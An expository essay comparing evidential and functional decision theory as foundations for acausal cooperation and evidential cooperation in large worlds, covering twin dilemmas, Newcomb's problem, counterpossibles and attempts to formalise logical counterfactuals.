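# Why researchers on acausal cooperation often use evidential rather than functional decision theory

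## What acausal cooperation is, and which theories of choice support it

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact, so they cannot exchange messages, observe each other, or reward or punish each other afterwards. Their choices are still related because they reason alike, and knowing this may give an agent a reason to cooperate that she would otherwise lack. Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose, and a decision-theoretic model of acausal cooperation has to specify how the agents' choices are related. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability that the other agent cooperates given that one cooperates oneself. Functional decision theory usually uses a claim about what would be true if an algorithm that both agents run gave a different output. Researchers on acausal cooperation often use evidential decision theory. Some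 argue for it, while others adopt it so that they can build a model, or decline to choose between the theories.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which the other player is the agent's perfect psychological twin. The two choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but they know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs below are in dollars, which stand for how much each player values the outcome.

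| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Her act has no effect on what her twin does in the other room, so she uses the same probability r that the twin cooperates when evaluating both of her options. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000r and defecting $1,000,000r + $1,000, so defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of r. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each.

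Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as asking which act would be the best news to hear one had taken. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q the same probability given that she defects. Cooperating has an expected value of $1,000,000p and defecting $1,000 + $1,000,000q, so she cooperates whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.001. With a perfect twin, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

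Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever it is run. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an agent who asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. If it leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it leads to defection, both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates.

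Followers of EDT and FDT therefore do the same thing in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that cooperation between twins is not new, since EDT already recommended it, but they insist that their method is different and closer in spirit to CDT's. Like a follower of CDT, a follower of FDT asks what an option would bring about, but she treats the option as the output of a mathematical function rather than a physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference gives FDT an advantage in other problems, where they say a follower of EDT gives up good things to avoid bad news.

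### Cooperation among twenty similar players

The dependence between perfect twins' choices is total, so their case doesn't show how much dependence cooperation needs. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a larger game, adapted from a 1983 article by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C or D without consulting the others. Replying with C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while replying with D adds $5 to the sender's own. Hofstadter has picked the players because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one, and he tells them so. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

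If everyone cooperates, each player gets $38, while a lone defector among cooperators gets 19 × $2 + $5 = $43. If everyone defects, each gets $5, while a lone cooperator among defectors gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending a D than a C, so a follower of CDT sends a D.

For a follower of EDT the answer again depends on p and q, now the probabilities that any given other player cooperates if she does and if she does not. Nineteen players each contribute $2 with the relevant probability:

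- expected payoff of cooperating = 19 × 2 × p = 38p
- expected payoff of defecting = 5 + 19 × 2 × q = 5 + 38q

She should cooperate when 38p > 5 + 38q, that is, when p − q > 5/38, or about 0.13. This holds whether or not the nineteen others' choices are independent of one another, because expected values add either way. If she thinks each of them is 60% likely to cooperate if she does and 40% likely if she doesn't, cooperating is worth $22.80 and defecting $20.20. If the 60% were 50%, cooperating would be worth only $19, so she would defect. The twin dilemma is a poor guide to how similar two agents have to be, because its prize for joint cooperation is a thousand times the gain from defecting, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

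A functional decision theorist can do nearly the same calculation. On a strict reading of FDT, when the agent imagines her algorithm giving a different output, only the players who run exactly that algorithm change their answers with her. Let s be the probability that any given other player runs it. By cooperating, she gains 38s and loses 5, so she cooperates if s > 5/38. Among twenty people who merely think alike, s might be close to zero. The evidential agent uses the same threshold but applies it to how much her own choice shifts her expectations about the others, and many kinds of similarity could shift them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want so strict a reading of FDT, since they write that imperfections in a predictor's model of an agent weaken the dependence without eliminating it. Whether their theory justifies this claim is one of the main points in dispute between the two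 formulations.

The probabilities in the evidential sum are the agent's own degrees of belief, which can differ from observed frequencies. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, their observed choices would show no correlation, because neither would ever vary. The relevant correlation is in the beliefs of someone unsure what such agents do, who will think the second more likely to cooperate after seeing the first cooperate.

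Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. He wrote that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it, and he thought that rational players likewise figure out the rational answer, each knowing that the others will reach it too. This argument had little to do with evidence, and it is arguably closer to the language of functional decision theory than to that of evidential decision theory. Oesterheld instead argues mostly from the similarity of the players' decision algorithms, partly because there is rarely an authority to vouch that everyone is rational. He treats common rationality as the special case of perfect correlation.

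A player who defects because of a rule that exempts only herself should expect the others to defect for similar reasons. In Oesterheld's example, a man called Dennis would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players don't care how much money Dennis gets, but they reason in broadly the same way he does, so Dana would arrive at a rule that exempts Dana.

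### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld does not think the donation game has much direct application on Earth. People usually know a good deal about how others will behave, so their own choice adds little evidence about what others will do. He proposes applying the reasoning to agents about whom we know almost nothing.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to benefit the values of similar agents in distant parts of a large universe, because doing so is evidence that they do likewise. It assumes that the universe, or a collection of universes, contains vast numbers of such agents, nearly all of them beyond the reach of any signal. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to what she values, or add 100 units to what agents elsewhere value, for instance by founding a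 happy society that makes art and does science. Far away, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has run into diminishing returns and could relieve a lot of suffering with little effort. Each would gain if both helped, but neither will ever find out what the other did, so promises, threats and reputation cannot enforce cooperation. Cooperation has to depend on a relation between their two choices, and anyone modelling ECL must specify that relation before deriving recommendations from the model.

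The relation to any single distant agent can be very weak. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents in the universe do not correlate with us on this question. If a billion do, and one's own cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, one can expect ten million more cooperators. The relation also does not extend to every intelligent agent. Cooperating for superrational reasons is no evidence about what agents who reject such reasons will do, and Oesterheld thinks superrational cooperation would be fruitless in a donation game with nineteen people who make fun of the idea.

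Large numbers alone don't settle the matter, though. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) observe that agents who share one's values also tend to act as one does, and that they divert resources away from those values when they cooperate. They argue that in a big enough population, the strength of one's correlation with each individual agent matters less than the ratio between how strongly one's choice bears on agents with different values and how strongly it bears on agents with the same values. They call the size of this ratio highly contested. Oesterheld had already considered the worry that we correlate only with near-copies, who would mostly share our values and leave little to trade. He was sceptical of it, because an agent can follow EDT while valuing almost anything. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025)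 is much less confident. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate far more with those who share their values, and doubts that ECL should guide what humans or early AI systems do.

*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Finnveden, 2023) suggests that, if the idea holds up, people should care more about other actors' values for the universe at large and should consider whether they can affect how future actors treat ECL.

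Authors usually distinguish ECL from acausal trade, in which agents try to simulate one another and each helps on condition that the other does. In ECL, agents do not simulate each other, and only their similarity connects their choices. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that this distinction is principled. To work out what a similar but non-identical agent would do, given its own choice, an agent has to reason about another agent that is trying to work out the same thing about it. Treutlein thinks this raises much the same questions as trade by simulation. If so, the conditional probabilities that seemed to be simple inputs to the donation game result partly from the players' own deliberation.

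Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and Treutlein still used that name in the title of a 2018 essay. The later papers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Treutlein gives the old name in a footnote, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the research also mentions it, but neither explains the change. The researchers' writing about decision theory is mixed, so the word "evidential" should not be taken as a sign that they had settled on EDT.

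### Who holds which position

Among academic philosophers, the main rival to EDT is CDT, and FDT hardly features. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher David Lewis showed to have the same structure as the twin dilemma. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Followers of CDT take both boxes because their choice cannot change what is already inside, while followers of EDT and FDT take only the opaque box. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. Defenders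 of CDT admit that one-boxers end up richer but say that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the act she foresees, and that any agent is free to be the sort who predictably takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) can justify cooperating with copies in some cases. Oesterheld describes an agent who learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play the donation game against her copies tomorrow. If she can bind herself today to cooperate, she should do so even under CDT, because her commitment will causally influence every copy. This argument doesn't apply to agents who already exist elsewhere and do not descend from her future self, and ECL mostly concerns such agents. Oesterheld allows for a weaker version of the argument if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since future branches do descend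 from the present. Treutlein also counts some revised forms of CDT, such as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's, among the theories that support cooperating with an identical agent.

Most people who write about ECL do not try to settle the dispute with CDT at length. Nguyen and Aldred assume in their introduction that cooperating with a copy is rational. Their companion piece, the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), goes over the arguments against CDT and describes a wager due to William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and colleagues. If EDT is right, one's choices bear on a great many correlated agents, so the stakes are much higher than if CDT is right. Even a modest credence in EDT may therefore make its advice decisive. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with applying the wager to someone who is nearly certain of CDT, but they don't think such certainty is justified.

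Oesterheld finds the case against CDT much stronger than the case for it, but says that superrationality works in most of the alternatives and that his paper takes an "impartial stance" between them. When he writes a condition for cooperation as a formula, he uses conditional expectations and labels them as belonging to EDT. Elsewhere, he suggests viewing the correlation between similar algorithms as a logical one, which is closer to how functional decision theorists talk. Citing this founding paper as an argument for EDT over FDT would therefore misread it.

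Treutlein uses EDT throughout, and presents this as one of several simplifying assumptions. The formal model of ECL is based on conditional expected utilities. Treutlein believes that the analysis carries over to other theories that take account of dependence between similar agents, but doesn't explain how. Treutlein also sets aside the questions of what this dependence consists in and how to tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent. EDT and FDT differ on these questions, so the model shows that EDT is workable for analyzing ECL, but not whether it is correct. For readers who are unsure about decision theory, Treutlein offers only the wager just described, which requires some credence in EDT but no more than that.

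Nguyen and Aldred take no side either. What matters to them is that each of the non-causal theories arguably gives a reason to cooperate with a near-copy, an agent who reasons much as one does but does not run exactly the same algorithm. In the FAQ, however, they add a reservation about FDT alone. They write that it lacks a clear formalisation, so it is unclear whether and how the logical connection between full copies extends to near-copies. Their best guess is that FDT's proponents at least want it to extend that far. A good enough formalisation would resolve this reservation.

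Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues for an evidential approach within functional decision theory (FDT) and its close relative, updateless decision theory. Each theory can have a counterfactual or an evidential variant. The counterfactual variant evaluates an algorithm's possible outputs by logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if the algorithm gave an output that it does not give. The evidential variant evaluates them by conditional probability. Kollin prefers the evidential variant because real agents would only approximate an ideal theory, each in its own way, and so would rarely run exactly the same algorithm. Kollin concludes only that, other things being equal, the evidential variant is better if you want your theory to cooperate robustly with opponents who are similar to you. Kollin assumes this goal without trying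 to prove it, and says that there is no neutral measure of performance by which one decision theory beats another.

When people say that this field prefers evidential to functional decision theory, they may mean that it prefers EDT to FDT as whole theories, or only that it prefers conditional probabilities to logical counterfactuals. Kollin's argument supports the narrower claim, which one could accept while keeping most of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from FDT.

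The field is also very small. In early 2024, Nguyen and Aldred knew of no organisation devoted to ECL and no public critiques of it. The only researchers they could name were the Center on Long-Term Risk, a team at the funder Open Philanthropy and a couple of individuals at Carnegie Mellon University. With so few authors, their shared use of one formulation is weak evidence that it is right. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the original research took place, now states that "ECL is not currently one of our research priorities". An older version of its overview, which listed a podcast from 2025, did not include that sentence.

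## Defining the dependence between two agents' choices

Treutlein's model of ECL takes as given how likely other agents are to cooperate if one cooperates oneself. These probabilities are meaningless without a definition of "if". EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that it occurs if she does the act, and adds up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories in this form, so that they differ only in what "if she does the act" means.

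### The two definitions

Under EDT, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(w | a) × U(w),

where the sum covers every possible world w. A world, for this purpose, is a description detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and U(w) is its utility to her. Cr is her credence function, which assigns probabilities to propositions in light of what she has observed. Cr(w | a) is her credence in w given that she does a, and the usual definition makes it a ratio:

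Cr(w | a) = Cr(w and a) / Cr(a).

She does the act with the highest total, so anyone who knows her credence and utility functions can work out what EDT recommends. The formula has no terms for causes, algorithms or copies. Having a twin affects the total only because she gives little credence to worlds in which the two act differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

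P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and E denotes expected value. The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears twice because the agent reasons about her own decision function. On the right, it refers to a variable in her model of the world that represents the function's output for the inputs P, G and x. She can refer to this variable without knowing its value. She sets it to each available act in turn, calculates the expected utility, and picks the act for which it is highest.

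The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs have an arrow from each cause to its effects. To calculate the effect of do(X = a), one deletes the arrows that lead into X, sets X to a, recalculates everything downstream of X and leaves the rest unchanged. A follower of CDT performs this operation on her physical act. No arrows lead from her act to her twin's choice, so that choice stays the same. A follower of FDT performs the operation on the output of her decision function. Her graph has arrows from this output to her own act and to her twin's, so both acts change.

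The two formulas can give the same expected values from different inputs. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 under both theories, and taking both boxes is worth $11,000. The evidential agent uses her 99% credence that the opaque box is full given that she takes only that box. The functional agent gets the same probability from an arrow in her model that runs from her decision function's output to the prediction. Without that arrow, she would take both boxes, as a follower of CDT would, even if her probability distribution still contained the correlation between her choice and the prediction.

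Yudkowsky and Soares want more than correlations because they think an agent should ask what would happen if she did something, not what she should expect on learning that she did it. Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Learning that she picked up the $1 would suggest that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. A follower of EDT can reply that if she has looked around and seen no such man, her credences already take this into account. The quality of her decision then depends on the quality of her credences, as it does in harder cases.

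### What each theory's model must contain

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts the three theories into a common notation, which makes their requirements easier to compare. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, such as a decision, a prediction or a payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each event that determines how the event responds to its inputs. For a decision D, this second variable is the agent's decision rule. U is the agent's utility and Obs is what she observes.

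| Theory | What the agent maximises | What her model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Expected U given D = d and what she observes | Probabilities |
| CDT | Expected U given do(D = d) and what she observes | Probabilities, and the effects of intervening on her act |
| FDT | Expected U given do(decision rule = d) | Probabilities, a variable for her decision rule, and the effects of intervening on it, including logical ones |

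FDT's formula also leaves out what she observes, a feature that matters in other problems but not between twins.

Pearl ranks models in three levels by the questions we can answer with them. Models at the bottom level contain only associations, those at the second also predict the effects of interventions, and those at the top also support counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT requires only the bottom level. A follower of EDT can use a causal or mechanised graph but doesn't need one.

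The word "logical" in the last row matters most for acausal cooperation. MacDermott and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between two agents whose identical source code compiles into the same policy. An intervention on one agent's policy could change the physical result of compiling the code on her machine. The other agent's policy would then stay the same, and the shared code would only explain why the two policies usually match. Alternatively, the intervention could change how the code compiles everywhere, which would change both policies. Both graphs are valid because they represent different interventions. An FDT agent needs the graph with logical effects, because she would defect if she used the physical one.

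A follower of EDT cooperates on both graphs. Her decision is evidence about her policy, and therefore about the shared code and what the other agent will do, whichever way the arrows run. Two modellers who disagree about what depends logically on what can therefore still agree on what EDT recommends, provided they agree on the probabilities. I think this is the best technical reason to use EDT when modelling acausal cooperation.

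MacDermott and colleagues also say that the evidential model is easier to obtain. One can estimate its probabilities by recording what similar agents observe, do and receive when they face the same problem. For CDT, one would have to assign acts at random from outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. The evidential model's advantage is smaller when the other agents are in distant parts of the universe, because nobody will ever have records of what they did. The credences then have to come from reasoning about what such agents are like.

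### The charge that the counterfactuals are undefined

What an algorithm returns on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's algorithm returns "cooperate", it is impossible for it to return "defect" on that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything other than 7336. But to evaluate defecting, she must suppose that it returns "defect". Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

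Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They first write the theory with an operator that would take any logical sentence and return the probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence is true. Because they don't know how to define this operator, they replace it with a graph, G, and assume that the agent already has the graph. They say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and that Pearl's framework may not allow a satisfactory way to do it.

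They also considered having the agent ask how she would do if she used a different function, rather than suppose that her own function gives a different output. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function does so as if it behaved like the other one. She would then need to know what would follow if her actual function gave a different output, which is the question she was trying to avoid.

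Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though the claim or its negation is likely a contradiction. I don't find the comparison very reassuring. Mathematicians are uncertain about an unsettled conjecture, and conditional probabilities are designed to handle uncertainty. But a follower of FDT must also be able to evaluate an output that she is sure her algorithm doesn't give. When mathematicians are sure that a claim is false, they mostly suppose it in order to derive a contradiction.

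Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If supposition in FDT worked the same way, then supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

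Presumably the agent should therefore refuse to draw some of the consequences, but then her probabilities become incoherent. While she supposes that her algorithm returns "defect", she should stay certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the algorithm returns "cooperate". She would then be certain of the premises of a valid argument while denying its conclusion, which no classical probability function allows. Schwarz adds that Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief. That theorem assumes that probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

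Schwarz also asks how much else changes with the supposition. FDT might recommend B in one problem and B′ in another. If we suppose that it recommends A in the first problem, does it still recommend B′ in the second? If it doesn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. If it does, the trouble for ECL is arguably worse. In Oesterheld's example, the two agents can offer different kinds of help, so even if they ran the same algorithm, they would run it on different inputs. Changing its output for one input alone would not change the distant agent's choice. A proponent of FDT would want the two outputs to change together, but the definition does not specify when they should.

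Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which is a contingent claim. This avoids the impossibility, but she still has to decide what to suppose about her twin. If she supposes that she were different and otherwise changes only what causally depends on her, her twin stays as he is and she has no reason to cooperate. If she treats being a cooperator as something she might learn about herself, she will expect her twin to be one too, but then she is using conditional probabilities.

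The philosopher William MacAskill objects to an earlier step, deciding whether two things run the same algorithm. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) compares our calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there, the foreign calculator computes the negative of every answer. If it means the opposite, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that they are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them. A loose standard of sameness would also count too many things as running the agent's algorithm. If some aspect of the US economy happened to have the same structure as that algorithm, she would have to imagine it changing too whenever she imagined deciding otherwise.

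The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably doesn't run exactly the agent's algorithm, so FDT's advice depends on what a different algorithm would have returned if, impossibly, the agent's had returned something else. According to the blogger, there is no fact of the matter about that.

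Bentham's Bulldog considers the obvious repair to FDT, which is to ask what one would expect on learning that one's algorithm gives a certain output. This question has an answer, but asking it turns FDT into a version of EDT that evaluates outputs from a prior standpoint. Suppose that a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes and that the predictor simply checks for the gene. Learning that one's algorithm takes one box would then be evidence that one lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, whereas FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations. One could count only correlations with other algorithms, but the problem would return if an algorithm checked for the gene. Proponents of FDT therefore need a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as a shared sense of humour, and that isn't just the correlation between their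 outputs. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such a measure exists, but sees no problem with having a credence that one's twin cooperates given that one cooperates. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that CDT is probably right, and so has no stake in defending EDT.

The claim that FDT never gives advice seems too strong to me. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares stipulate that implementations of the same function have identical results, even in counterfactual scenarios. For two computers that run the same program on the same input, this settles what to suppose about one computer's output given the other's, and MacAskill's worry about interpretation has little force. The difficulty arises when agents are less similar than this, as nearly all the agents who matter for ECL are.

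### Replies on behalf of functional decision theory

Defenders of FDT often say that CDT has the same problem. In Pearl's theory, an arrow from X to Y means roughly that intervening on X would change Y. Intervening is already a causal notion, so nobody has reduced causation to anything simpler. MacDermott and colleagues note that a causal model must specify how to intervene on and measure each variable. Followers of CDT take a causal graph as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask to do the same with a graph that also contains logical facts.

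The comparison between causal and logical dependence is limited, because we can use a causal concept without a reductive definition as long as we can test claims that involve it. Researchers test causal claims by changing something at random and observing the result, but no one can randomise what a mathematical function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Pearl with a compelling account of how to infer causal structure, and admit that there is nothing comparable for logical structure. Even if the comparison were perfect, it would help FDT only against CDT, because a follower of EDT needs neither a causal graph nor a logical one.

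Another reply draws on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted, and of improving those probabilities with more computation. These probabilities have many of the virtues of ordinary ones, but one can use them without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. This partly answers Schwarz's complaint about incoherence. But although logical induction is the best-developed tool for this job, attempts to derive logical counterfactuals from it have yielded only a conditional probability over logical facts, such as the probability that another program returns "cooperate" given that one's own does. The result is an evidential version of FDT, and an agent who uses it acts as FDT recommends in some problems but not all.

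A third approach does not use logical counterfactuals. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a response to Bentham's Bulldog, grants that FDT as stated relies on counterpossibles and does not define when two algorithms are the same. It proposes that the agent start from what CDT recommends, then look for parts of the world whose behaviour matches her own decision process once she relabels inputs and outputs. MacAskill's two calculators match in this sense because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's output into the other's, whatever the sign means. The match only has to cover behaviour relevant to the decision. The agent then weighs each possible match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT if she expects to gain by doing so.

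In the twin dilemma, let m be the probability that the twin's decision process matches the agent's, and suppose that the twin defects if it doesn't. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000m and defecting $1,000, so the agent cooperates if m is above 0.001, the same threshold as under EDT. Unlike EDT, the proposal excludes correlations such as the one between a gene and taking both boxes, because nothing suggests that changing the agent's decision would change the gene. The recommended checks for a match include reading code, comparing outputs over many inputs and running randomised trials. These work for a program on a nearby computer, but an agent considering ECL can't use any of them on a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal, so she has to rely on a credence about how its choices correlate with hers.

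### Three ways to build a logical causal graph

In *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), Vivek Hebbar tries to supply the missing graph directly. Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others, and that this relation has a direction. On this view, the fact that my algorithm takes one box causes the fact that the predictor fills it, and not the other way around. Hebbar wants to define this relation the way statisticians infer ordinary causal graphs, by checking which variables are independent given which others. For instance, two effects of a common cause are correlated but become independent once one knows the cause, whereas two independent causes of a common effect become correlated once one knows the effect. With enough variables, such patterns rule out most of the possible graphs.

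The simplest of Hebbar's three proposals uses the agent's own model of the world. A real agent can't work out every logical fact, so she needs probabilities for logical facts anyway, including joint probabilities. One can infer the dependencies from these probabilities and draw the graph that fits. The method fails for facts she already knows, because anything with probability 1 is trivially independent of everything else. She would need a way to forget such facts or return to a time before she knew them, and a reasonable model of the world might not include one. Hebbar has no specific proposal for this, but suggests that one might literally restore a past state of the agent or erase certain arguments from her memory.

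The next proposal is to model the world with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements. It updates these probabilities in numbered steps, which gives a natural way to return to an earlier state of ignorance. If the agent now knows what her algorithm returns, she can use the probabilities from a step at which the question was still open. Someone still has to choose the step. If it is too early, the probabilities may not yet reflect that two programs are related, and if it is too late, they may already reveal what both programs return.

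Hebbar's last proposal doesn't require ignorance. The Kolmogorov complexity K(X) of a string X is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings share information if it takes less to describe them together than to describe them separately, that is, if

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y) > 0.

Hebbar applies the same idea to arguments. Roughly, two logical facts are related if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of one makes the other easier to prove. Because people are often confident of mathematical claims that nobody has proved, Hebbar would replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without establishing it. If two programs share most of their code, much of an argument about what one returns could be reused for the other, even if the agent already knows both results. Hebbar still wants to check whether the resulting graphs match the intuition.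 A commenter on the post objected that a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove, so the measure can detect when facts support each other but not when they count against each other.

None of the three approaches is finished. In Hebbar's best overall formulation, the agent begins with an intuitive guess about what causes what, checks it against the dependencies and revises it until the two fit. Hebbar says a proper formalisation would remove the guess. Several causal graphs can also fit the same dependencies but imply different effects for the same intervention. Hebbar hopes that real graphs are rich enough that this won't matter.

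The first two proposals also start with probabilities over combinations of logical facts. Someone who had these probabilities could already calculate how likely another agent is to cooperate given that she does, and could apply the evidential formula without drawing a graph. Drawing the graph is an extra step meant to discard some of the correlations, so whether to take it depends on whether one thinks they should be discarded.

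Hebbar is undecided about this. One version of the operator cuts the connections between the agent's choice and the logical facts that lead up to it, as Pearl's does. Another keeps them and is therefore a variant of EDT in which the agent forgets some of what she has observed. Hebbar thinks the second version is more likely to behave as ECL requires. This makes sense if distant agents decide as she does because the same considerations persuade them. Those considerations come before either choice, so an operator that cuts the agent's choice off from them also removes her reason to think her choice is evidence about theirs. Even if someone completed the functional formulation, then, it might not support ECL as well as the evidential one does.

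### Acts of probability zero

The evidential formula also has a gap. Cr(w | a) is a fraction with Cr(a) as its denominator, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that she won't do a. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by having a follower of EDT ignore any act of probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will take one box, or certain that she will take both, then does what she expects. As they note, citing Spohn, sufficiently extreme credences can make her do anything, whatever else she knows about the world. In the twin dilemma, a follower of EDT who is certain that she will defect never compares defecting with cooperating, so she defects, as she expected.

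Most people are never certain what they will do before they decide, but a program that can read its own source code might be. What a program returns, given its code and input, is a mathematical fact, and classical probability theory assigns probability 1 to every such fact. A reasoner who satisfied the theory perfectly would therefore give probability zero to every act but one, and would have nothing to compare. The same feature of algorithms makes trouble for FDT, which requires an agent to suppose that its algorithm returns something it mathematically cannot. An agent using EDT must instead avoid working out in advance which acts are mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related problem for the evidential variant of FDT, which is that no one has formally defined conditional probabilities that work with false logical sentences.

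The usual answer is that a deliberating agent can be uncertain about what her algorithm returns because she is still working it out, just as one can be uncertain about a long sum before doing it. This seems right to me as a description of ordinary deliberation, but it means EDT also needs to assign probabilities to logical facts in a way that breaks the classical rules of probability. Logical induction might supply such probabilities. The answer also doesn't rule out an agent proving something about her own choice while still deliberating, which the Troll Bridge puzzle exploits.

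It might seem simpler to give every act a small positive probability, for instance by supposing that the agent's hand sometimes slips. This makes the fraction well defined, but it can produce the wrong number. Say that a follower of EDT is 99% confident that she will defect against her twin, and consider two explanations of the remaining 1%:

- Her algorithm returns "defect", and each twin has an independent 1% chance of slipping and cooperating by accident. Given that she cooperates, she has slipped, and this says nothing about her twin. Cooperating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while defecting is worth $11,000.
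- Neither twin ever slips, but she has a 1% credence that the algorithm they share returns "cooperate". Given that she cooperates, her twin does so too. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

In both cases she thinks it 1% likely that she will cooperate, but EDT recommends opposite choices. Requiring every act to have positive probability therefore doesn't guarantee acausal cooperation. The probability has to come from uncertainty about the agents' shared reasoning.

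Some philosophers treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, so Cr(w | a) can have a value even when Cr(a) is zero. This solves the mathematical problem, but the agent still needs some basis for deciding what her twin would do, given an act that she is certain neither of them will choose. I doubt that deciding this is much easier than answering the question about counterpossibles that she hoped to avoid.

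### Whether the problem moves into the credence function

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the evidential formula doesn't explain how to construct the agent's initial credences, and that this may be hard if they include credences about what she will do. Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure and Ellery Eells's metatickle defence have both been proposed for handling self-knowledge under EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret them as ways of constructing credences that push the probability of taking one box to zero, in which case a follower of EDT takes both. Given the parallel with the twin dilemma, one would expect such an agent to defect against her twin. An EDT-based case for acausal cooperation must therefore also assume that the correlation remains when the agent knows about her own reasoning.

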